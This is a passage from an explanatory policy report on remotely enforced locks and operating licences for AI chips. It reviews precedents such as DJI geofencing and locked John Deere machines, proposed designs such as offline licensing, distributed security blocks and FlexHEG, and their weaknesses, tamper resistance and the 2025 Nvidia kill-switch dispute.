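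The strictness varied by zone. DJI's *Airport GEO Zones* describes Authorization Zones around runways, where the drone would not fly until a user with a verified account unlocked the zone. In an Enhanced Warning Zone, the user only had to confirm a warning. Esri's *Unlock DJI No-Fly Zones in Site Scan Flight for ArcGIS* explains to users of its mapping software that Restricted Zones required special permission from DJI. DJI gave this permission as a licence. According to its programming guide *Unlock Flyzone Sample*, an app downloaded the licence from DJI's server and passed it to the aircraft with the matching serial number. Intel similarly tied its activation keys to individual processors.

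A drone could detect its position but not the purpose of the flight, so it could not distinguish a fire service from a trespasser. DJI therefore needed people to review requests, which became one of its reasons for abandoning the block. American pilots could get instant approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator, for some flights near airports, but then had to apply to DJI as well and wait for a manual review. DJI acknowledged that the delays were especially hard on commercial operators and on public safety agencies doing lifesaving work.

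On 13 January 2025 DJI began replacing its Restricted Zones in the United States with Enhanced Warning Zones on most of its drones. The app still displays an alert, but the pilot can fly there anyway. The change took effect when the owner connected the app to the internet and accepted an update. DJI had started making the same change in Britain and parts of the European Union a year earlier.

DJI also argued that regulators hold the operator responsible for a flight and had not made geofencing compulsory in over a decade. They had instead chosen measures such as Remote ID, which makes a drone broadcast the equivalent of a number plate. DJI added that its old maps did not always match the FAA's, which confused pilots. The company denied any political motive and said there was no evidence that the European change had increased risk.

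Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, disagreed. Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* (2025) quotes him as saying there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety. He was particularly concerned about pilots who know little about airspace restrictions. A warning may be enough for a careful pilot, but some people will dismiss it without reading it.

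Remote ID also has a gap, because owners of drones weighing less than 250 grams, which the geofence had covered, can turn it off. Engadget gives the example of a small DJI drone that damaged a firefighting plane over Los Angeles in the week before the change. The drone may not have been broadcasting its identity, so the FBI expected to need other ways to find the pilot. But DJI's American no-fly zones were still in force at the time, so the collision is better evidence of the weakness of Remote ID than of the protection that geofencing gave.

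DJI now says GEO was always a tool for education, not enforcement. That is hard to reconcile with zones where a drone would not fly without the company's special permission, although it fits the system's original aim of preventing mistakes. There is little evidence of how well the block worked against people determined to get past it. The safety benefit is also uncertain because neither DJI nor its critics gave figures for the flights it prevented.

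DJI controlled the block and could remove it without asking anyone, because the FAA required only that drones warn their pilots. The clearest lesson is that a government relying on a chip maker's voluntary limits could lose them just as quickly if the maker decided that handling exceptions was too much trouble.

### The machines from Melitopol

CNN reported on 1 May 2022 that Russian troops had taken 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from Agrotek, a John Deere dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. Some of the machines travelled more than 700 miles to Chechnya, where satellite tracking last showed them in a village near Grozny. The thieves reportedly could not start the combine harvesters because someone had locked them remotely.

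The account of the lock came from a Ukrainian businessman whom CNN did not name, for safety reasons. He believed that the thieves had found people in Russia to help them bypass the lock, and said that they could still make some money by selling the machines for parts. It was not confirmed that they had done either. It was also unclear whether Deere or the dealer had sent the command, and how it reached the machines.

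If the report is accurate, a remote lock kept working after an enemy army had taken the equipment across a border, which makes this the most dramatic of the three cases. But it is weak evidence about a prepared opponent, because the thieves apparently discovered the lock only when they tried to use the machines. Anyone smuggling AI chips that were known to have a lock could plan for it and keep them offline. The reported attempt to get around the lock is plausible, since Motherboard found in 2017 that American farmers were using unofficial Deere software from Ukraine to repair their own tractors.

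Those farmers wanted the software because repairs to Deere's machines often require the company's own programs. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission and the states of Illinois and Minnesota sued Deere, alleging that farmers paid more and waited longer for repairs because Deere gave its only fully capable repair software to authorised dealers. Deere rejected the allegations. A delay of a few days can be costly during a harvest, when farmers have little time to bring in the crop.

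Many farmers and independent repairers therefore saw the Melitopol story differently from readers who enjoyed the thieves' frustration. The writer Cory Doctorow argued in May 2022 that what happened to the looters could happen to farmers anywhere. This is one form of the objection that a lock is a back door. An owner in a dispute with the maker, for instance, could lose the use of a machine mid-harvest.

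Deere could meet part of the objection by giving farmers the access they need to diagnose faults and install parts, without letting whoever has the machine clear a theft lock. The farmer's own password could release the lock, as with Activation Lock. But a farmer who held the only password could also refuse to let anyone else stop the machine, so a government that wanted to restrict an AI chip's lawful owner could not accept this arrangement.

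## Designs for operating licences on AI chips

An operating licence works only if something in the chip checks it and stops the chip from working when the licence expires. Researchers have proposed putting the check in a separate security component, in the firmware of existing chips, in thousands of small circuits across the silicon, or in a second processor that shares a sealed case with the AI chip. A check deeper in the hardware is generally harder to remove, but it takes longer to produce and does not cover chips that companies have already bought.

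### A security module that can block the chip

In *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS proposes a hardened security module for all high-performance data-centre AI chips. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software are genuine and up to date. Where the rules require it, it would also check for a current operating licence made for that one chip. If either check failed, the chip would not operate.

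The firmware check is useful even without a licence. After Nvidia released its faulty driver in 2021, owners of existing cards could keep using it because nothing forced them to update. On a chip with the proposed module, the maker could disable a flawed version, and owners would have to install the repaired one. A new version could also contain new limits, so the maker, or a government directing it, could change the rules after the sale.

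CNAS suggests introducing the system in stages. Makers would first send firmware updates with a simple operating licence to chips exported to places with a high risk of smuggling. They would then make the chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to alter them leaves lasting traces for inspectors to find. Later generations would be closer to tamper-proof, so governments could rely less on inspections. A government could also require the module now and start using the licence only if it is needed later.

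In a January 2024 report, CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security. It allowed a further four years for the new chips to become widespread, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms. Current AI chips contain some parts of the module CNAS describes, but CNAS has only sketched the full design.

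### Offline licensing through firmware

Offline licensing delivers a chip's operating licence as a file, so the chip never has to be online. Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, were among the first to propose it, in January 2024. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, they divided the system into the licence, a meter that records how much the chip has been used, and a throttling action that limits the chip when the licensed amount runs out.

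Petrie's 2024 firmware design describes the steps in detail. Suppose chip 7302 has used licences up to number 40, and its owner installs licence 41, which allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles.

1. The chip completes secure boot, which ensures that the licensing firmware is genuine.
2. The firmware finds licence 41 and makes four checks. The licence must name chip 7302, have a number above 40, grant a sensible amount (a negative one would fail) and bear a signature that matches the regulator's public key.
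3. The firmware records number 41 as used, then adds 10¹⁵ to the meter.
4. The meter falls by one with each clock cycle. When it reaches zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If there is none, it displays an error and does no more computing.

In step 3, the firmware records the licence number before it fills the meter. If it filled the meter first, an owner could cut the power before it recorded the number, and then use licence 41 again.

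In this minimal version, the meter does not keep its balance when the chip loses power, so honest owners would lose licensed running time. Licence 41 lasts a little under eight days of running time, so a power cut after two days would waste more than five. Replacement licences would also use up the chip's small supply of fuses faster. Petrie says that keeping the balance would take rewritable memory that outsiders cannot write to, which an existing chip may not have.

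The licence has no expiry date and runs out only through use. If the chip sat unused in a warehouse for a year, licence 41 would still be valid. An owner who stockpiled four such licences could keep the chip running for about 31 days after the regulator stopped granting new ones.

An attacker could also target the parts around the licence by interfering with the wires that feed the meter, finding a way to use the chip without triggering the comparison between meter and allowance, or disabling the mechanism that halts the chip. To counter the first attack, Petrie proposes fitting several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. To counter the second, the firmware could tie the comparison to operations that happen constantly and are hard to switch off.

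Petrie thought this would be easier to build than Nvidia's mining limit, since the firmware doesn't have to recognise what the chip is working on. In April 2024, Petrie roughly estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version, and a year until deployment. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 mentions secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie inferred from this that the chip has the essential features, but did not establish how much spare secure memory it has.

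Petrie described the design but did not build it. Two years later, Ansari still classed on-chip metering and hardware off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but lack working prototypes. But Ansari rated licences that rely on security features already in commercial chips as near-term, provided they do not have to resist a determined state. Starting with firmware is attractive partly because later hardware could accept the same licence files, so a regulator could set up its procedures early and keep them.

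### What the meter counts

Kulp and colleagues listed several quantities that a chip could meter. Modern AI chips already track many of them.

| Quantity | Work that it reflects |
|---|---|
| Uses of the floating-point units (arithmetic with fractions) | Accurate matrix multiplication |
| Uses of the integer units (arithmetic with whole numbers) | Fast matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Handling the model's internal numbers and its training data |
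| Data sent directly between chips | Training or inference spread over several chips |
| Data sent to the rest of the server | Saving a model's progress, loading training data |
| Energy | Overall use |
| Clock cycles | Overall use |

Matrix multiplication, the multiplication of large tables of numbers, makes up most of the work in training and running AI models. A meter that counted only floating-point operations would miss matrix multiplication done with whole numbers. Counting clock cycles would include that work, but it would also use up the licence while the chip was idle.

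Counting operations has the advantage that laws already use the same unit. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Suppose that a chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and has a licence for 10²¹:

10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

A licence that counts the work a chip does, and covers 11.6 days of constant use, lasts about 29 days if the chip is busy only 40% of the time. If the licence counted clock cycles instead, it would run out on the twelfth day however little work the chip had done.

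The throttling action determines what happens when the licence expires. In RAND's version, according to Ansari, the chip falls back to 1% of its performance. The chip in the example would then manage 10¹³ operations a second and need more than three years for another 10²¹. But someone with many throttled chips would still have useful computing power. A smuggler's customer with 10,000 of them would have the equivalent of 100 licensed chips without breaking the lock.

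The meter also has to be trustworthy. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with full control of the server can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current chips, including the H100. Ansari similarly says that engineers designed these counters to find faults in software, and that reusing them would be the cheapest form of metering but also the most vulnerable to cheating.

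Monfared and colleagues therefore tested whether an outsider could estimate a chip's use without trusting its counters. The outsider sends the chip a fresh random puzzle, such as multiplying two large matrices, and times the answer. If the rule is six answers a minute, the average answer must take no more than ten seconds. A chip that is secretly busy with other work will tend to be late. In their experiments, the delays revealed patterns of use. However, the puzzles take up power and capacity, and the researchers describe the results as indicators rather than proof. The method could help an inspector notice that a meter is not counting while the chip is busy, but it cannot stop the chip.

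### What a metered licence cannot see

A meter cannot detect what the work is for. The chip in the example performs the same 10²¹ operations whether its owner is modelling the climate or training a system to carry out cyberattacks. A regulator could ask about the purpose on the application form, as Petrie suggests, but the chip could not check the answer. Measurements can identify the workload to some extent, but the experiments on Nvidia chips showed that this method makes errors and can be evaded.

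Licences for individual chips also do not reveal whether the chips are being pooled. If 10,000 chips each have a licence for 10²¹ operations, together they can reach the European law's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in 11.6 days without any chip exceeding its allowance. The regulator could add up the licences it has granted to one company. This sum sets a useful ceiling, because a company with licences for 10²⁴ operations in total cannot train a model that needs 10²⁵. But above the threshold, the regulator cannot tell from the sum whether the chips trained one large model or did thousands of small jobs. Several companies could also combine chips that each had licensed separately.

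Kulp and colleagues proposed a separate restriction for this problem, called the "fixed set". A chip could exchange data at high speed only with a group of chips approved in advance, and its connection to all others would be slow. One version would limit connections outside the group to less than one gigabyte a second. Ansari reports that no existing chip has such a restriction, and that nobody has worked out which limit would prevent the largest training runs without affecting ordinary scientific computing. Developers are also learning to train models with less communication between chips. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the internal numbers set during training) on computers on different continents, connected by the ordinary internet.

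### Thousands of separate locks

A firmware licence depends on one check, so an attacker who defeats it controls the whole chip. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes replacing that single check with thousands of security blocks, each of which independently controls whether a small part of the chip can work.

Every block has its own random number generator, signature check and counter. The counter starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. When a block receives a licence signed for the random number it generated (its nonce), it raises its counter by the licensed amount, then lowers it by one for each operation. When the counter reaches zero, the block stops working. Since every part of the chip contributes to the result, a few stopped blocks should spoil the computation.

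The blocks would take up little of the chip. Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for each, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. A bigger burden is that the chip would have to send out roughly 10 kilobytes of nonces to obtain its licences, which may worry operators of data centres that let no data leave. A faulty block could also stop an honest customer's chip.

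Suppose that a chip has 1,000 blocks, that the attacker must defeat all of them, and that each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.99. If the attempts are independent, the chance of unlocking the chip is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

An attacker who tried this on 10,000 chips would most likely unlock none. This is the main attraction of the design, because it reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker has to succeed only once.

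However, the result is very sensitive to its assumptions. If each attempt succeeds with a probability of 0.9999, the chance of defeating all 1,000 blocks is about 90%. The result also depends on whether the attacker has to defeat every block. With a success probability of 0.99 per attempt, about ten blocks will typically survive. If the chip can still do useful work with 20 blocks shut, the attacker will nearly always succeed. Petrie therefore recommends checking in the finished layout that every route through the chip passes several blocks.

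The most doubtful assumption is that the blocks fail independently, since they may all be copies of one circuit. If there is a 1% chance that this circuit has a flaw that opens every copy at once, the chance of unlocking the chip is slightly above 1%. That is more than 200 times the earlier figure, and adding more copies cannot bring it below 1%. A stolen signing key would be even worse, because the thief could sign a valid licence for every nonce, and all 1,000 blocks would let the chip run even if none of them had a flaw.

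Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block to reduce the danger of a shared flaw. With ten designs of 100 blocks each, a flaw in one design would leave 900 blocks, and the chance of defeating those would be about 0.0001. Some blocks could use signature methods that should withstand quantum computers, and others could use no cryptography. A block without cryptography would hold 10,000 secret bits, which the authoriser also knows, and each monthly licence would have to include 50 of them, chosen at random. After about 100 licences in five years, an eavesdropper might know half of the secret and would have to guess the other 25 or so bits in a new request. That would take about 2²⁵, or 34 million, attempts, which is about a year with an enforced delay of one second per attempt.

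Combining several kinds of block helps against a stolen key only if the blocks depend on different keys. Petrie also proposes a separate key for each batch of chips, so that one theft would not unlock every chip.

Nobody has yet published a working AI chip with this kind of operating licence. Chip designers would have to build the licensing circuitry into a new product, but NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* rejects hard-wired kill switches as a permanent flaw.

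### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The designs so far enforce one kind of rule, a limit on how much work a chip may do. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, is a proposal for a device that could enforce many kinds. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that there be no practical way to bypass the check without ruining the chip, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The rules could include an operating licence or a limit on the type or size of a computation.

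The device consists mainly of a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world and monitors the instructions and data that pass. The enclosure surrounds the chip and the guarantee processor. If its sensors detect an intrusion, the device wipes its secret keys or blows fuses that permanently disable the chip. *flexHEG* (Dalrymple, 2025) adds requirements to protect the owner, including that the hardware must not serve as a hidden channel for surveillance. The designers recommend open-source security components such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for the guarantee processor, so that outsiders can inspect how it works.

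Unlike a simple meter, FlexHEG could deal with pooling. The guarantee processors would encrypt the traffic between chips, so they could determine which chips are working together and keep a joint count for each model. The count must not include the same work twice. Suppose a company trains a model with 6 × 10²⁴ operations, copies it, and trains the two copies separately with another 2 × 10²⁴ each. Each finished model has taken 8 × 10²⁴ operations, but the company has performed 10²⁵ in total. Adding the two models' counts would give 1.6 × 10²⁵, because the first 6 × 10²⁴ would be counted twice.

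Careful accounting of a chip's operations could also help show that its owner did not carry out some forbidden training. If a chip could have performed 10²¹ operations in a given period and the records explain 9 × 10²⁰ of them, at most 10²⁰ remain for anything hidden. Cryptographers can in principle prove claims about a computation with software alone. But *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, finds that these methods require far too much computation for AI at present, and argues that software checks are easy to undermine without secure hardware.

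Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider several ways makers could introduce such a device: building it into new chips, adding it to existing hardware, and changing only firmware or software. One of their options is to reuse the network interface controller, which connects a server to other servers. Adding the device to existing hardware is appealing because more AI chips without any such mechanism are sold every month.

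A single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but an attacker who defeats it has defeated the whole system. Ansari also points out that nobody has published a measurement of how much routing all traffic through a monitor would slow the chip. The enclosure has to let out a great deal of heat, and it keeps technicians from repairing what is inside. False alarms may be the most serious problem. If each enclosure mistook something harmless for an intrusion once in ten years, an owner of 10,000 chips would lose nearly three a day, and the loss would be permanent if the response was to blow the fuses.

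FlexHEG remains mostly a set of designs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues presented it in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (August 2024). The Survival and Flourishing Fund then invited applications for research to demonstrate that it is feasible (*SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)*, 2024). In 2025 *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still called the devices conceptual and recommended working on offline licensing and fixed sets in the meantime. The designers are confident that some version can be built, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on the complexity of the rules. They say strong physical protection could take several years.

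### Authorisation by several parties

Two rival governments might both accept a lock on AI chips if neither could operate it alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes international agreements as the area where the guarantee processor has its most distinctive advantages. The lock uses ordinary cryptography. The chip stores the public keys of all the parties and accepts a licence only if enough of them have signed it. Petrie's firmware design mentions two thirds as a possible threshold.

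Requiring more signatures makes a licence harder to forge, because a thief has to steal a key for each one. But it also makes it easier for the governments that hold the keys to stop other people's chips, because fewer of them need to refuse to sign.

| Signatures required | Keys a thief must steal | Governments that can block renewal together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
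| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to ten, so no choice protects strongly against both dangers. If all nine must sign, theft is very difficult, but a single government could shut down every chip by refusing to sign new licences when the current ones ran out. The same would happen if a government failed to answer because of a war or a broken computer system.

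Some proposals would require this approval for particular training runs instead of for the whole chip, like the rule that two officers must act together to launch a nuclear weapon. A missing signature would then delay one run and let other work continue, but the chip would have to recognise which work belongs to that run.

Ansari gives multi-party control of training runs the lowest of four readiness ratings, "speculative", and reports that no prototype exists. The open questions include a purely technical one, how long approval would delay the start of training, and three that are not purely technical: who may sign, how signers manage their keys, and what the chip should do when a signer does not respond.

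### Prototypes of 2025 and 2026

Engineers have begun to build or simulate parts of these designs, but none of this work has produced an operating licence on a data-centre chip.

In 2026, two Princeton students wrote circuit designs for restraining a graphics processor. In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, Forzani (2026) added a module that receives a 64-byte message, checks it with a secret key and a counter, and then disables or slows the processor. In tests on two experimental processor designs, the module accepted genuine messages and rejected repeated ones. The check took about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a millionth of a second at 1.5 billion cycles a second, so speed should not be an obstacle, and neither should size. But the module depends on receiving an order to stop, which the chip's owner could block.

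*The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026) describes a way to throttle a graphics processor. Simulations showed that cutting off some of the processor's shared memory banks slowed it effectively, and Malek designed a circuit that does this while the processor is running. A licensing system could use such a circuit to reduce a chip's capacity instead of shutting it down.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes GUARD, a related prototype for the military's own equipment, led by the defence company Northrop Grumman. It combines an Nvidia processor with a security component that must determine that the surroundings are safe before the processor may handle critical information. The military wants this lock on its equipment, as phone owners do on their phones, so the project tests the enabling step without the conflict between owner and licence issuer.

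The most complete demonstration, *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026), runs on a small embedded board. Its chip, a Zynq-7020, combines an ordinary processor with reconfigurable circuits, including an accelerator for matrix multiplication. Normally, software starts each job by writing a series of values into the accelerator, which runs any job it receives. *WADJET* puts a gate between the software and the accelerator. A separate board approves a job by encrypting its full list of 12 values together with a sequence number. The gate checks the whole list, confirms that the number is higher than any previous one, marks the approval as used, and only then passes the values to the accelerator.

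In tests with a language model running on the board, the gate let through all 21,000 approved jobs and blocked all 14,700 that El-Hadedy had altered or sent again. El-Hadedy also proved from the circuit's code that the release mechanism behaves correctly for every possible input. The gate adds about ten microseconds to each job, or about two milliseconds to each pass of the model, which takes 210 jobs.

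This is good evidence that hardware can withhold work from an unmodified accelerator until it has verified a fresh, unused approval. Each approval covers one multiplication, so it is much narrower than a licence for 10²¹ operations. A regulator could hardly sign 210 approvals for every pass of every model, though a company might use such a gate to control its own software. The values in a job specify memory addresses and matrix sizes, which don't indicate the purpose of the work.

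The gate also relies on protections that the owner of an AI chip would be well placed to remove. It shares a secret key with the approving board, so anyone who extracted it could forge approvals. A reset erases the key and the record of used approvals, and El-Hadedy assumes that untrusted software cannot trigger a reset or load a different key afterwards. The work does not cover physical attacks.

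## How far the comparison with phones and servers holds

Some owners of licensed AI chips would have the money, skill and motive to take a processor apart, a combination that phone thieves and server customers rarely have. The table compares the two established kinds of lock with the proposed one.

| | Activation lock on a phone | Paid feature on a server | Operating licence on an AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
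| Whose interest the lock serves | The owner's | The seller's, and sometimes the buyer's | A government's, or several governments' |
| Who has the device | After a theft, the thief or a later buyer | The paying customer | The lawful owner, or a smuggler's customer |
| Attacker's resources | Usually small, though some export networks are large | Often large, but contracts and the need for support discourage cheating | Up to those of a state |
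| Value of one device | Hundreds of pounds | Thousands of dollars for a processor, far more for a mainframe | Tens of thousands of dollars |
| Contact with a server | At setup, after someone erases the phone | Once for a permanent key, regularly for some rented capacity | At every renewal, online or by file |
| Harm of a mistaken lock | One person loses the use of a phone | A company loses extra functions or spare capacity | A whole data centre may stop |

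The comparison with phones works best for an AI chip stolen from a data centre, because the company that lost it, like the owner of a stolen phone, wants it to stop working. It is weaker for a smuggled chip, whose new owner has paid for it and wants it to run. It is weakest when a government wants to restrict a lawful owner. Intel's and IBM's customers were lawful owners too, but they could decline the locked features and still have a working machine.

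The more valuable a device is, the more an attacker can afford to spend on unlocking it. Suppose a way around a lock costs $10 million to develop and then works on every device of that model for free. If unlocking adds $300 to a phone's value, the attacker has to unlock about 33,000 phones to recover the cost, but if it adds $30,000 to an AI chip's value, about 330 chips are enough. Petrie designs mainly against a secret project with $1 billion to unlock at least 10,000 chips. That budget allows up to $100,000 per chip, which would make sense only for someone who could not buy the chips legally.

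### Attackers with the hardware in hand

In *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS distinguishes three settings by how much attackers will spend and whether they mind being caught.

- In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious to avoid discovery. A cloud company that reports its chip use to its own government would usually fit here.
- In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. An example would be a government that has signed a treaty and secretly trains a forbidden model.
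- In an openly adversarial setting, they spend very large sums and do not care who finds out. A state that has seized foreign-owned chips might behave this way.

IBM's customers belong in the first setting. Phone thieves don't fit any of the settings well, because they don't care whether Apple knows about an attack but have little money to spend on one. So neither precedent shows how well a lock holds up against an attacker with both physical access and a very large budget.

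CNAS warns that commercial versions of these security features are not usually designed for such an attacker. For example, Ansari cites RAND's finding that Nvidia designed the H100's protections for cloud computing, where several customers share the hardware, and that they do not protect the processor's operation from physical attack. Intel's Software Guard Extensions have also had a series of serious flaws.

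*TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, an essay on trusted execution environments, gives a hopeful explanation for this record. It argues that recent attacks such as WireTap and Battering RAM succeeded because customers had not demanded stronger protection. Intel, for instance, once protected its enclaves' memory against replay but removed this because it slowed the processor. *Confidential Computing's Inconvenient Truth* (2026), also by a supporter of the technology, is less optimistic. It points out that the list of vulnerabilities grows every year and that hardware roots of trust have a limited life. Both may be right. Governments could pay for stronger protection, but an AI chip stays in use for years, and nobody can replace its root of trust after manufacture.

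CNAS estimates that this work would take 18 months to four years, assuming serious effort by the leading chip firms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates one to five years for tamper-proof chips and rates their feasibility as medium. These are expert judgements, and they would be too optimistic if Nvidia, which opposes hard-wired kill switches, did not cooperate.

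### Tamper evidence, tamper resistance and inspections

Tamper evidence only reveals an attack afterwards, while tamper resistance makes the attack harder or more expensive. A tamper-proof chip would defeat every attacker who matters.

Tamper evidence is useful only if somebody looks for it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check each other's compliance, therefore recommends random inspections unless the chips are also tamper-proof. It also counts switching off secure boot as tampering. Sealed server cases or tamper-evident cameras could provide a second record of any interference.

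Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose that a data centre has 10,000 chips, that its owner has altered 1,000 of them, and that an inspection always finds the traces. The chance that a random sample of 30 chips contains no altered ones is about

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04.

If the owner had altered only 100 chips, the inspectors would need to sample about 300 for similar confidence. Small-scale cheating is harder to find, but 100 unlocked chips are much less useful for training a large model.

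Inspectors can sample only the chips they have access to, so smuggled chips need tamper resistance. CNAS describes a reported case in which a smuggler bought 2,400 AI chips through a Malaysian shell company, put them in a data centre there to mislead inspectors, and then sent them on to China. A check for tampering in Malaysia would have found nothing if nobody had altered the chips yet. Once the chips were in China, their new owner could have tampered with a lock without worrying about leaving traces.

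An operating licence would not by itself have stopped those chips either. Because a licence can be sent as a file, the shell company could have kept requesting licences in Malaysia and forwarding them to China. Before refusing a licence, the issuer would have had to discover through another inspection or a location check that the chips had moved. CNAS therefore says these mechanisms need a system for tracking who owns each chip.

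Ansari's April 2026 security assessment sorts attackers by their resources. Commercial firms would mostly look for flaws in the firmware and the licence check. Well-funded groups outside government could also measure a chip's power use to extract secrets, or disturb its voltage while it checks a signature. States could edit the circuits with a focused ion beam, a tool that removes or deposits material at a microscopic scale.

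Ansari argues that for the first two groups, the lock only has to make cheating more expensive than compliance. For states, it would be enough if attacks left evidence, as in inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. But evidence alone would not stop a state from using the chips, so the other parties to an agreement would still need a response, such as sanctions or tighter export controls.

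The case for this lower standard rests on the claim that even a state would find it impractical to alter thousands of chips one by one. The claim is convincing for Petrie's design with many separate locks. If an attacker had to edit 1,000 blocks on each of 10,000 chips, and each edit took an hour, one machine would need more than 1,100 years. The claim is less convincing for a lock in firmware, because a state could take a few chips apart, find a flaw and exploit it through software on all the others. Ansari considers a hidden change during design or manufacturing the more serious threat from states, since it could affect an entire production run.

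Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors per block leave enough room for protection against power measurements and voltage attacks. But even if each block were three times the size, 10,000 of them would take up only 1.5% of an H100's transistors. The extra design work may be a bigger obstacle than the space.

### The back-door dispute of 2025

A lock that no outsider could break might still be dangerous because of the power it gives to whoever controls it. This objection became prominent in the summer of 2025, after the United States lifted export restrictions on the H20, an Nvidia AI chip. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained hidden means of access (Kicevski, 2025, *Nvidia Firmly Denies Any Secret Backdoors or Kill Switches in Its GPUs*). Nvidia denied that it did. In a blog post on 5 August, its chief security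 officer, David Reber, repeated the denial and urged American policymakers not to require such features (Brodkin, 2025, *Nvidia warns of “disaster” if it has to put kill switch*).

Nvidia argues in the post that any built-in way to disable a processor would help hackers and hostile governments. Its processors are used in CT scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems, where a sudden shutdown could kill people. Nvidia also argues that a kill switch deliberately creates a single point of failure, while good security uses several layers of protection so that no single failure can bring down a system.

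The post's main historical example is the Clipper chip of 1993. The chip encrypted communications, but the American government kept a means of decrypting them, an arrangement called key escrow. Nvidia says that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system and that the mere existence of government access undermined users' confidence.

Clipper let officials read private communications, whereas an operating licence only determines whether a chip may run. Clipper is therefore weak evidence that a licence would expose anyone's data. It is more relevant to the danger of letting only a few people or organisations hold powerful keys, and to how buyers might react.

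CNAS uses Clipper as an example of bad design and contrasts it with Apple's Secure Enclave, which helps deter theft and protects users' privacy. This is a fair reply to the claim that all hardware locks are insecure. But the Secure Enclave mostly serves the phone's owner, so its popularity does not show that people would accept a lock designed to work against them.

Nvidia rejects the comparison with "find my phone" features for a similar reason. It says they are optional software that the user controls, while a hard-wired kill switch is like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. The phone features are only partly software, since a locked Mac depends on its security processor and on Apple's servers. Nvidia's point about control is stronger, because even if a seller told buyers about an operating licence in advance, the buyers could not release the lock themselves.

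Some existing products are harder to classify. A reader's comment under security expert Schneier's post *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025) quotes the security company Absolute's claim that its technology is in the firmware of over 600 million devices. The company says that, once activated, the technology survives even a new hard drive. Nvidia objects to features that are permanently present, as this one is, but this one stays off until someone chooses to use it.

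Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the dispute, because it wants to sell chips in China and elsewhere without a feature that might put buyers off. It had already limited cryptocurrency mining on its graphics cards, although that limit never disabled a card. Neither fact refutes Nvidia's argument that hostile governments and hackers would try to gain control of a kill switch.

### Audits, narrow powers and shared keys

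Supporters of hardware locks have proposed open designs so that outsiders can look for back doors. A buyer would also need to know that the finished chip matches the published design. Petrie suggests taking apart and photographing a random sample of chips. This could reveal a change that affects a whole production run but would probably miss a few altered chips intended for one customer. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined threats from design through manufacture, concluded that no single checking method gives sufficient protection, and recommended combining several.

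An audit of the lock alone would not have answered the Chinese regulator's question. If Nvidia published the design of a licensing circuit but kept the rest of the chip secret, a suspicious buyer could still worry about the rest.

Another reply is that the lock can have very narrow powers. Petrie's security goals include ensuring that the blocks cannot leak data, manipulate computations or stop legitimate use. To get a licence, the chip sends random numbers and receives signatures, which reveals almost nothing about what the chip is computing.

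The security module that CNAS proposes would allow broader control, because whoever signs its compulsory firmware updates could do more than refuse a licence. CNAS sees the ability to change the rules after a sale as an advantage, but a foreign buyer might see it as the main danger. Designers could reduce that danger by using separate keys for licences and firmware, and by building limits into the hardware that no update can override.

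The range of locked chips could also grow. CNAS would focus on data-centre chips, which would leave out many of the devices on Nvidia's list, but it says limited mechanisms on consumer graphics processors may be useful if governments later restrict their export.

Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of computing power, has warned with Anderljung and Belfield, as Ansari notes, that intrusive measures could infringe civil liberties and that central control of computing could entrench existing inequalities of power. In another study, Heim and colleagues found that nobody could yet verify the details of a workload without directly observing the customer's code or data, although the technology was getting closer. For now, enforcing a rule about what a chip computes would therefore be much more intrusive than enforcing one about how long it runs.

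The same study rates control by cloud companies as highly feasible, because they already suspend customers who break their rules. If a cooperative cloud company owns the chips, a government can restrict a customer without a hardware lock. This approach does not help with chips in the customer's own building, where a hardware lock would add the most.

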